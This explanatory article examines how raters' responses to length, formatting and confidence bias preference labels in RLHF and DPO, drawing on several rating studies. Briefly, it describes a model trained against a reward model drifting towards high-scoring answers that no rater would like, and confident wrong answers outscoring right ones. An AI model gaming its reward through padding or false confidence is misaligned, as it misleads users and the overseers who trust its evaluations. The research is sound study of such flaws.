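# How rater instructions and surface cues bias preference judgments of AI answers

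## How people's ratings of AI answers are collected and used in training

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare the answers their models produce. They use the comparisons to rank models and to train them further, so that later answers resemble the ones people preferred. This training method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone who judges answers, whether a crowdworker, an expert, or a user who clicks on the better of two replies.

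Raters reward accuracy, but they also respond to how long an answer is, how confident it sounds and how it looks. All of these reactions enter the training data through their ratings.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages. In one pair, the user had asked for the name of Chris Tucker's first film. One model replied in 44 words that it was *House Party 3*, from 1994, and that Tucker's breakthrough came a year later with *Friday*. The other used 55 words to name *Friday*, then say it was not his debut after all and give *Panther* (1995) instead. The shorter answer is correct, while the longer one names two wrong films with complete assurance. These answers differ by 11 words, compared with an average of 91 across the collection.

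### The rater's choice

A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces different answers on different runs. Developers can also put answers from different models side by side, as Mikhailov and colleagues did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of the full process and describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and showed them four to nine answers to each prompt.

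Raters follow labelling guidelines, which are written instructions on what to look for and how to choose. Under the guidelines for the Tucker pair, the rater made five decisions, each with two or three sentences of explanation. Four were criterion scores, which are judgments of a single quality (here relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety). The fifth was an overall score, a judgment of which answer is better, all things considered. The rater called the pair a tie on relevance, naturalness and safety. After looking Tucker up on Wikipedia, the rater preferred the *House Party 3* answer on truthfulness, and preferred it overall for the same reason.

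That is how the process should work, but this pair is unusually clear. Raters called truthfulness a tie in 86% of English comparisons, which could mean that both answers were accurate or that nobody found the mistake.

Rating tasks vary between projects. The InstructGPT raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and completed a yes-or-no checklist, which included an item for invented facts, before ranking all the answers from best to worst. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes contractors for OpenAI who read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT's replies. Their instruction guide calls for replies that are accurate, helpful and written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Guidelines differ considerably in what they prioritise, and some, like this one, include style among the criteria.

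This process produces a preference label, which records the outcome of a comparison, such as "A is better than B". The label usually leaves out the rater's reasons. In the InstructGPT pipeline, only the rankings went into the next stage, so a label from a rater who had checked Tucker's filmography would look exactly like one from a rater who thought the shorter answer read better.

### From labels to scores

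No company can afford to have a person judge every answer a model produces during training, which may run to many thousands. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. They want answers that raters would prefer to receive higher numbers. The link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

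P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Suppose the *House Party 3* answer scores 1.2 and the *Panther* answer scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 0.69, so about 69 out of 100 raters should choose *House Party 3*. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Because the formula uses only the difference, scores of 5.2 and 4.4 would also give 0.69.

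To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until it assigns the raters' actual choices as high a probability as possible. If the model still scores the *Panther* answer 0.4 higher halfway through fitting, the formula gives the rater's choice, the *House Party 3* answer, a probability of only 0.40. The next adjustment then raises the *House Party 3* score and lowers the *Panther* score. Ouyang and colleagues repeated this over rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The number of comparisons was many times larger, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

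The reward model cannot look anything up. It has only the text of the two answers and what it retained about film history from earlier training, and the label does not specify which difference between the answers mattered. The preferred answer was correct, shorter, and free of contradictions. Any of these could explain the choice, and only a large number of other pairs can separate them. Where correct answers also tend to be longer or better laid out, even a large number of pairs may not separate correctness from those features.

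Surface cues are features a rater can notice without checking the content, such as length, tone and formatting. They matter at this stage because raters tend to respond to them in the same way. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so many labels reflect individual taste or mistakes. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a shared preference remains. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the best-fitting scores put the longer one ahead by 0.2, and collecting more labels only makes that estimate more precise.

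### From scores to a changed model

Preference training adjusts the language model itself so that it produces answers that raters, or a reward model, score highly. Ouyang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-3 that they had trained to imitate example answers written by their contractors. They then had this model answer about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached, used the reward model to score each answer, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

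Nobody checks facts in this loop. If the model is asked about another actor's debut and invents a film, training discourages the invention only if the reward model happens to score invented films lower. A confident, fluent wrong answer can score higher than a clumsy right one. Training also affects general habits as much as single facts, so a slight preference for length in the scores can become a strong tendency to write long answers.

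Developers subtract a penalty from the reward model's score that grows as the probabilities the model being trained gives to words move away from those of the starting model. An answer that the starting model would almost never have written therefore needs a much higher score to offset the penalty. Developers do this because a reward model is reliable only on the sort of text it was fitted on. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT, for example, involved answers from models that had learned from demonstrations alone. On very different text the scores are guesswork, and a model trained to maximize them can end up producing answers that score very highly but that no rater would like. The penalty depends on the size of a change and not on its direction, so a shift towards longer answers is penalized as much as an equally large shift towards more accurate ones.

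Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by how much more probable the model now makes it than the starting model did, then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the two answers' scores. Training on the Tucker pair would make the *House Party 3* answer more probable relative to the *Panther* answer. The comparison with the starting model serves the same purpose as the drift penalty. DPO simplifies the engineering, but it uses the same labels, so any bias the raters share still enters training.

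Preference training works overall, even though surface cues distort it. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

### What it costs to check a fact

A rater can see at a glance that one answer is longer, has headings or sounds confident. To check whether it is true, the rater has to pick out the claims, search for each one, read a source and decide whether it confirms or refutes the claim. Even the Tucker question takes more than a quick lookup. A page about *Panther* would confirm that the film came out in 1995, but only a chronological list of Tucker's films can show that it was not the first.

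Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, suggest that raters look for shortcuts, relying more on fluency and similar properties than on qualities that take effort to verify. Consistent with this, when several raters in their study checked the same answers for errors, agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer but 0.64 on factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

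Published datasets differ widely in how much effort they pay for:

| Task | Pay | Time per pair | Looking things up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues: overall scores for two answers | £0.30 a pair | under 1.4 minutes | no instruction to do so |
| Hosking and colleagues: error checks on two answers | £0.60 a pair | under 2.8 minutes | Wikipedia or Google |
| Mikhailov and colleagues: five judgments, each with reasons | $25 an hour | 12 minutes on average | reliable sources; reject the pair if checking takes over 15 minutes |

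The median rater for Hosking and colleagues earned more than £13 an hour, which, given the pay per task, implies that each task took under three minutes. In that time, the rater had to read a prompt and two answers, look for at least seven kinds of error in each answer, and search the web to check facts.

Pay per item also means that raters earn less per hour when they take more care. A rater who spends 1.4 minutes on a £0.30 pair earns about £13 an hour, but adding a single three-minute search cuts that to about £4. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, though an employer can bring it back by limiting the time per task. A *Guardian* report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a rater on Google's Gemini models whose allowance per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words per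 response. Such raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. The article also includes Google's reply that the ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, though even in that role they help decide which system looks better.

The 15-minute limit in the last row of the table spares raters hopeless searches, but it also excludes from the dataset the answers whose errors are hardest to find. Results from such a dataset probably overstate how well raters detect falsehoods in general.

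Raters may stop reading before they reach an error. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid participants $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs of answers, from a set of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They often made up their minds partway through. The words they skipped tended to be near the ends of answers, and they skipped more of the answer they rejected. Reading by mouse is slow, and some participants complained about it, so the method may have encouraged skipping. Participants who read less also did not disagree with each other more. But if raters skip an answer's last paragraph, a mistake there cannot count against the answer, even though the paragraph makes it look longer.

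A human rater who is paid $25 an hour and spends 12 minutes on each pair of answers costs $5 per pair. This explains the appeal of a model judge, a language model that does the rater's job. Mikhailov and colleagues ran 396,900 judgments by twelve model judges for an estimated $660, or roughly a sixth of a cent each. However, ten of the twelve favoured the longer answer more often than the human raters did.

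Some ratings credited to people may come from AI models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that contractors on OpenAI projects are not allowed to use AI for their ratings and that several had lost their jobs for doing so. These projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. It is hard to know how common that is. Hosking and colleagues inserted answers written for a different prompt, and raters marked them down more than 97% of the time, so most of their raters were evidently paying attention. But a rater could pass that test without checking any facts, because an answer to the wrong question is obvious from its first line.

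## When rewarding style is an error and when it is a preference

Researchers often describe raters as biased towards long or neatly formatted answers. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) distinguishes a neutral sense of the word from a critical one. In the neutral sense, a bias is any systematic tendency that settles a question the evidence leaves open. For instance, the eye receives a flat image, so a shaded circle could bulge outwards or inwards. The visual system settles which by assuming that light comes from above, and this bias usually helps people see better. In the critical sense, which the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness.

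A rater who picks the longer answer 60% of the time has a bias in the neutral sense. Calling it a bias in Kelly's sense requires saying which answers the rater should have picked.

Kelly's definition of bias is a little too broad. A critical review of his book *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of a basketball referee who penalizes the attacker whenever a defender steps into his path, although the rules put the fault on the defender. His calls depart systematically from the rules, but he treats both teams the same, so most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. Raters make this kind of mistake too. A rater who sincerely believed that *Panther* was Chris Tucker's first film would mark down every correct answer to a question about his debut, long or short, without favouring any surface cue.

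For preference labels, a definition that avoids this problem is the following. Raters are biased towards a surface cue, relative to a given standard, if changing the cue alters how often they choose an answer even though nothing that counts under the standard has changed. In the terms of the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores then has two parts:

score difference = difference in quality + *w* × difference in length

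Quality here means whatever the standard covers, and *w* is zero for unbiased raters. Suppose the length term gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.2, as in the earlier example of raters who preferred the longer answer 55% of the time. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5, unbiased raters would choose it 62% of the time and biased raters 57%. The biased raters still choose the better answer most of the time, so their bias shows only across many pairs.

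The same test works for reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies it to school mathematics, using a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer to each problem. The aim is only that length should not affect the score when correctness is the same, not that reward models should ignore length in general.

### Hard cases

Suppose someone asks why their bread did not rise. One answer says the yeast was probably dead, and a longer one says the same and explains how to test yeast in warm water. A rater who prefers the longer answer as more useful shows no bias, because the answers differ in usefulness. If the same rater is instead asked which answer is more accurate, and both are right, they should call a tie, and scoring the longer answer higher would be an error.

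A recipe is easier to follow in bullet points than in a paragraph because a cook can look away and find the place again, so the formatting is part of the answer's quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 examples from a dataset for training reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show a bias, because some of those prompts surely called for a list. It would be a bias if people also favored lists on prompts where prose works better.

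When a confident answer is right, a rater's preference for it doesn't show whether the rater checked it or just liked its confidence. Suppose one answer states flatly that Tucker's first film was *House Party 3*, and another names the same film but adds that it may be wrong. Choosing the first answer is reasonable, but one rater may choose it after checking the film and another because it sounds sure. The second rater would also choose an answer that confidently named the wrong film, *Panther*, over one that hesitantly named *House Party 3*. Distinguishing the two raters therefore requires pairs in which the confident answer is wrong.

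Rewarding padding that adds nothing comes closest to a pure error, since hardly any standard favours such padding. But it is hard to write padding that adds nothing. To illustrate padding, Bharadwaj and colleagues took a one-sentence answer on the benefits of exercise (a healthier heart, stronger muscles, less stress) and made it wordier. Their longer version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, and a rater might prefer it for those details.

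Brevity can also be a problem. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that had been told a user likes short answers. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, that share fell only from 97% to 94%. A rater comparing a short answer with a long one for this user has to weigh what the user asked for against what the user needs to know, and the definition of bias doesn't determine which should be the standard.

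### What the rater's judgment is for

The choice of standard depends on why the rater is consulted. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. If the designers disagree with a label, they can overrule it. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened contractors partly by how often the contractors agreed with them.

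When ratings are treated as evidence, a rater is more like a witness. If the rater disagrees with the designers, they have reason to change their minds, because the rater may know something they do not. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or what people in a community believe or like. Coyne's example is 2022 work at Anthropic, in which researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

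On the authority view, raters have a say in what the model does because of who they are, much as jurors or members of a small legislature do. A lone contractor has no such standing, but Coyne thinks a group could gain it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions.

Now take a rater who prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word answer containing the same facts:

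| Role | Standard | Is choosing the longer answer an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | Yes, if they want brevity; no, if they like a fuller style |
| Evidence about a fact | The truth | Yes, since the answers are equally accurate |
| Evidence about users' tastes | What users actually prefer | Only if most users would choose the shorter answer |
| Authority | A fair procedure and a reasonable reading of the question | No |

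Coyne limits the authority of raters. A group that rules on harmfulness, for example, must at least use a reasonable view of what harmfulness is. Raters also can't make *Panther* Tucker's first film by voting for it, so Coyne treats factual accuracy as a matter for evidence. He assigns style mainly to extension, because there is no objectively right tone and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. Raters may still know something about customers' tastes that the designers do not.

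The common defence of long answers, that people like them and should therefore get them, depends on who the raters are. It treats raters either as evidence about users' tastes or as an authority. In both cases, the usual way to get a credible result is to use a representative pool, and removing raters who disagree with the designers would undermine that credibility. InstructGPT's 40 or so screened contractors do not meet these conditions. A company that trains on such labels can fairly say that its own staff wanted fuller answers, but the labels are poor evidence that the public did.

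Many guidelines leave the rater's role unclear. The InstructGPT contractors had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own views. The overall scores mix these standards, so there is no single standard for judging whether a preference for length is an error. He recommends using separate raters and instructions for each quality being judged. He leaves open how to weigh the results against each other, which a developer must decide when the better-written answer contains a mistake. Separate ratings also help less if raters' general impressions influence their scores for specific qualities.

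### The argument that length is quality

A bolder defence is that raters make no mistake even about quality, because longer answers really are better. Its premises are:

1. Longer answers usually contain more that the reader can use.
2. Raters notice the extra material and choose the longer answer because of it.
3. When the shorter answer is better, raters choose the shorter one.
4. Where raters do go by length alone, it is a good enough guide that they mostly end up with the better answer.

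If these are true, a preference for length is for the most part a preference for quality.

Longer answers often contain more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by asking for more or less depth, precision, completeness and the like. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons they showed to lawyers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length effects from reward models, concedes that people often favour detailed answers and that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

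One objection to rewarding length is that longer answers also contain more errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automated system checked each claim against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google. About 94.5% of claims were supported at 100 words and 90.5% at 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the 500-word biography has nearly five times as many true claims as the 100-word one and more than eight times as many false ones. Whether the longer biography is better depends on how much false claims harm the reader. Newer models can probably state more facts reliably about most people, so their accuracy may start to decline at greater lengths.

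Raters can choose longer answers for the extra material only if they read it, and de Langis and colleagues found that the words raters skipped tended to be near the ends of answers. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent a median of 1.92 minutes on a comparison, although half the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more. Each output appeared in two comparisons, so a lawyer had sometimes read it already. The lawyers chose the better output in 64% of the pairs with the smallest length gaps and 66% of those with the largest, even though a larger gap should have made the choice easier if they were responding to the amount of extra analysis. They seem to have responded more to which output was longer than to how much longer it was.

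Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths to find out what happens when the better answer is the shorter one. They kept each excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent output by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new weaker memo was 2,000. Twelve lawyers returned to judge 300 such pairs. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% in the original pairs.

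Suppose that the swap reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else. Write *Q* for the advantage due to quality and *L* for the advantage due to length, both in percentage points. Then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

and so *L* is 13.3 and *Q* is 7.0. On this estimate, about two thirds of the excellent outputs' original advantage over an even split went with length. The margin of error is wide, with quality's share lying somewhere between 6% and 57%. The assumption is also questionable, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that has to write twice as much may add useful analysis. The lawyers would then have been rewarding a real improvement.

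The evidence from medicine is a clearer warning, though it is only correlational. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer and tended to score worse on safety-critical qualities, whether the case descriptions were short or long.

Length is a weaker guide to quality in AI answers than in timed student essays. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the "appropriate heuristic" view of essay marking, which holds that length is a good enough guide by itself, with the "judgment bias" view. The first view has some force in a timed exam, where writing a lot in half an hour takes fluency. Among the German and Swiss students in the study, those with better English did tend to write more, with a correlation of 0.36. But a language model can produce 500 words as easily as 100,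 so length is little evidence of its ability. The value of the heuristic also depends on the genre, since a good email is usually shorter than a good essay. And if training makes every answer longer without adding content, length stops being a sign of quality.

The argument is therefore strongest when answers are short enough that extra words usually make them more helpful, and weakest when errors have serious consequences or raters don't read to the end.

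### Evidence that could decide the question

The most direct way to test whether a cue affects choices is to change the cue and keep the content fixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then undid each change in a second rewrite, so that both answers in a pair were its rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. Across the five cues, the correlation between having more of the cue and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models.

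On average, then, people slightly disliked these cues, which suggests that some of their apparent preference for them in ordinary data comes from the accompanying content. Lists were an exception, as people liked them about as much as the reward models did. The raters also had to justify each choice in writing and knew that the researchers would reject careless work, so they probably read more closely than most raters do. A rewrite can also add new content, as the exercise example shows.

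Raters can instead be compared with experts, but this works only if the experts are themselves free of the bias. Fleckenstein and colleagues gave 84 trainee teachers essays that professional examiners had already scored, chosen so that short, medium and long essays had the same expert scores. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 out of 5 and the long ones 2.70. Measured against the examiners' scores, the trainees were biased against length, but the same gap would appear if the examiners had favored long essays.

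But the experts may have been biased towards length. In a separate analysis of 2,389 essays, length explained a further 24% of the variation in expert scores after the researchers controlled for the students' English proficiency and background. If examiners add marks for length, a short essay with a score of 3 is better than a long one with the same score, and the trainees were right to prefer it. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices judge better than trained examiners, so they treat the experts' preference for length as at least partly appropriate, but their data cannot test this assumption. Expertise does not guarantee that raters will ignore length, since the practising lawyers who reacted so strongly to it had a median of ten years' experience.

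The easiest method is to run a regression on existing votes. An analyst records the length, formatting and quality of each answer and estimates how much each of these factors contributes to people's choices. Some chatbot leaderboards use a version called style control, which holds length and formatting statistically fixed when estimating a model's strength. Length is a confound because it varies with quality, which makes its own effect hard to isolate. If an answer is better because it explains more, holding length fixed removes some of the credit it deserves. If the analyst measures quality badly, the estimated effect of length also includes the effect of quality that the measure missed.

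### What people say they value and what they reward

PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, records both people's stated priorities and their ratings. Crowdworkers from dozens of countries first rated how important various qualities were in an AI's answers. In each of the several conversations they then held, up to four language models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the records of 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

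Participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. Creativity averaged 69.8, and reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. The survey had no questions about length or formatting.

Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message from the same participant, allowing for the model that wrote each answer and its position on the screen. They computed twelve features from the text, some meant to match the qualities in the survey. Length had the strongest association with ratings:

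| Feature | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. They perceived answers with lists and headings as more helpful.

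A participant can care about facts and also like a full answer, so rewarding length doesn't contradict a stated preference for facts. Nobody had asked these participants how much they cared about length. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words. At that length, another sentence often adds something useful, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would prefer 800 words to 500.

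Two further findings count against treating the reward for length as mere bias. Chen and colleagues first tested whether people who gave a quality high priority also rewarded the text feature meant to represent it, and found no reliable link on average. They then replaced the text features with other participants' perceptions of each model. This time, people who ranked a quality relatively high gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on that quality. The link disappeared when the researchers paired priorities with the wrong qualities, so the stated priorities did reflect what people rewarded. However, if length makes answers seem more factual to everyone, people can agree about which models seem factual and still be wrong.

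Participants' ratings also matched the requests in their written feedback. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. They estimate that someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length about 6 points less weight, roughly enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the software that detected these requests missed most of them. It found at least one request for a longer answer from 24% of participants and for a shorter one from 7%. Participants' liking for length looks a good deal like a preference, since they can put it into words and it varies with what they ask for.

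The study is observational, so something that tends to accompany length could be producing the higher ratings. Participants also reported their perceptions after the conversation ended, and only for the answer they had rated highest.

Its measure of factuality is crude as well. Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words of text, so an invented date raises the score as much as a real one. The score had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. The analysis therefore cannot show whether longer answers seemed more factual because they were, or because their length misled people. The second would be an error under Coyne's evidence role. Distinguishing the two takes experiments in which researchers plant the errors and so know which answer is wrong.

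## Longer wrong answers against shorter right ones

To find out whether raters would choose a long wrong answer over a short right one, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in AI answers and varied their length at the same time. They took 40 questions that need no special knowledge, leaving out mathematics, coding and creative writing, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer each one in 12 ways. Six kinds of answer came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50:

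- correct
- one minor factual error
- about three minor factual errors
- about three major factual errors
- correct, but with an advanced learner's spelling mistakes
- correct, but with an intermediate learner's bad grammar

GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited it where necessary. One question was how to deal with stress. The correct answer recommended exercise, sleep, a healthy diet and support from other people. The version with minor errors advised ten hours' sleep and meditation with an invented professional called John Zen. The version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

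The study compared each kind of answer with the other 11 on all 40 questions, once in each order, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 377 crowdworkers in the United States judged about 14 comparisons each, so a typical comparison got a single judgment. They picked one answer or called a tie, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but their expertise was in English, which didn't specially qualify them to judge answers to questions about stress.

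### Expected win rates

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains points with each win, more of them if the opponent had the higher rating. If two answers have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, then

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where about 174 Elo points correspond to a score difference of 1.

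Crowdworkers' judgments gave long answers with major errors an Elo rating of 1025 and short correct answers a rating of 970. That 55-point gap implies that crowdworkers would choose the long wrong answer about 58% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−55/400)) ≈ 0.58. Experts' judgments gave ratings of 892 and 1029, a 137-point gap in the other direction, which implies that experts would choose the short correct answer about 69% of the time.

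The same calculation works for the milder errors and for the two model judges in the study, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. Each figure below is the expected win rate of the short correct answer:

| The long answer has | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 35% | 35% | 14% | 23% |
| About three minor errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |
| About three major errors | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |

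The first row may not show a mistake by the raters, since a reader might sensibly accept one made-up name in exchange for twice as much advice. The raters' judgment in the last row is harder to defend, because no reasonable standard favours ten cups of coffee a day as a cure for stress. Crowdworkers judged the last two rows almost the same way, whereas the experts and both model judges turned against the long answer once its errors became serious.

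The experts seem to have cared about length at least as much as the crowdworkers did. Cutting a correct answer from 100 words to 50 lowered its score by 121 points with crowdworkers and 133 with experts. Adding major errors to a long correct answer lowered its score by only 66 points with crowdworkers but by 270 with experts. By a raw count of choices, Wu and Aji found that, of the four groups, the experts favored longer answers least, though they also called more ties. Whether or not the experts cared less about length, they did better with serious errors mainly because they noticed them or took them seriously.

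GPT-4 sometimes preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one, even when its written explanation identified the errors. The model judges' instructions listed level of detail as a criterion, and Wu and Aji think this explains some of the preference for length. A judge following such instructions may find an error and still decide that the extra detail outweighs it.

### How much weight these figures can bear

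The win rates are estimated from ratings, and few of the comparisons behind those ratings were directly between these two kinds of answer. Crowdworkers compared a long answer with major errors to a short correct one in 80 of their 5,280 comparisons. If the experts' 200 comparisons were a random sample, only about three would be of this type. The experts' 69% therefore comes almost entirely from how the two kinds of answer did against the other ten, with about 33 comparisons for each kind. Chance could explain much of a 137-point gap based on so few comparisons.

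Crowdworkers' ratings also span a narrow range, from 921 to 1091, so even the best kind of answer should beat the worst only 73% of the time. GPT-4's ratings range from 582 to 1482. Among the short answers, crowdworkers rated those with one minor error 32 points above the correct ones. That difference is presumably noise, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on a gap of 55 points.

Skimming explains the preference for the long wrong answer better than careless clicking does, since a rater who only glances at two answers can still see which one is longer. Random clicks would pull every win rate towards 50%, which would explain why the win rates are bunched together, but they wouldn't favour either answer. If half the crowdworkers had clicked at random, the other half would have had to choose the long wrong answer 66% of the time to produce the overall 58%.

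Crowdworkers and experts hardly agreed on individual comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with GPT-4 almost as little, at 0.09, so the low agreement doesn't discredit the crowdworkers in particular. The two model judges agreed with each other at 0.51. Wu and Aji knew which answers contained errors, so the experiment doesn't depend on treating any group's choices as the truth.

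The easy questions also limit the result. Raters can reject an answer of ten cups of coffee a day without looking anything up, so crowdworkers who chose it were probably not reading closely. A question about drug doses or tax law would test knowledge as well as attention, and the errors would be harder to see. Raters might then rely on length even more, or they might take the task more seriously. The experiment used 50- and 100-word answers, so it can't show how raters would choose between answers of 500 and 1,000 words. Asking for a separate judgment of accuracy helped GPT-4 but did little for the crowdworkers.

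### Where extra length stops helping

Hosking and colleagues plotted raters' overall scores against word counts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive, then fell. The researchers connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

The number of factual errors that raters marked followed a different curve, rising for both very short and very long answers. Long answers make more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. The increase for short answers is harder to explain. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first, which then influences their search for errors. If so, raters may also suspect that an answer that seems thin is wrong, and a short correct answer could be marked down for both.

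The curve is a correlation across different answers and does not control for what the longer ones contained. It also depends on how soon a model starts repeating itself. Raters marked repetition in 5.6% of the answers from each of two Cohere models, but in only 0.3% of those from MPT 30B. A model that can write 1,000 words without repeating itself may keep benefiting from length well past the point where these older models began to do worse.

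### Programmers judging ChatGPT

Programming answers offer a more realistic test, because the errors occur naturally and the raters can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. In the final version, published in 2024, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% contained unnecessary material. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 214 for the human answers that the site's users had accepted.

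Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones on up to eight questions. Both answers had the same fonts and code formatting and appeared in random order. Participants had 20 minutes and could search the web or test code, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They also rated the human answers more correct (4.41 versus 3.21 out of 5), more concise and more useful.

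So raters did not generally fall for the longer answer. More worryingly, participants failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable solutions and logical-sounding explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to missing errors.

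ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so participants who ignored correctness altogether would have picked a wrong answer in about 62.5% of the cases where they chose ChatGPT. The study collected 56 pairs of ratings, and roughly 20 favoured ChatGPT, so the observed 77% is only about three wrong answers above that baseline. This is no evidence that programmers are drawn to wrong answers. But participants who were successfully filtering out errors should have picked wrong answers well under 62.5% of the time, and there is no sign that they did.

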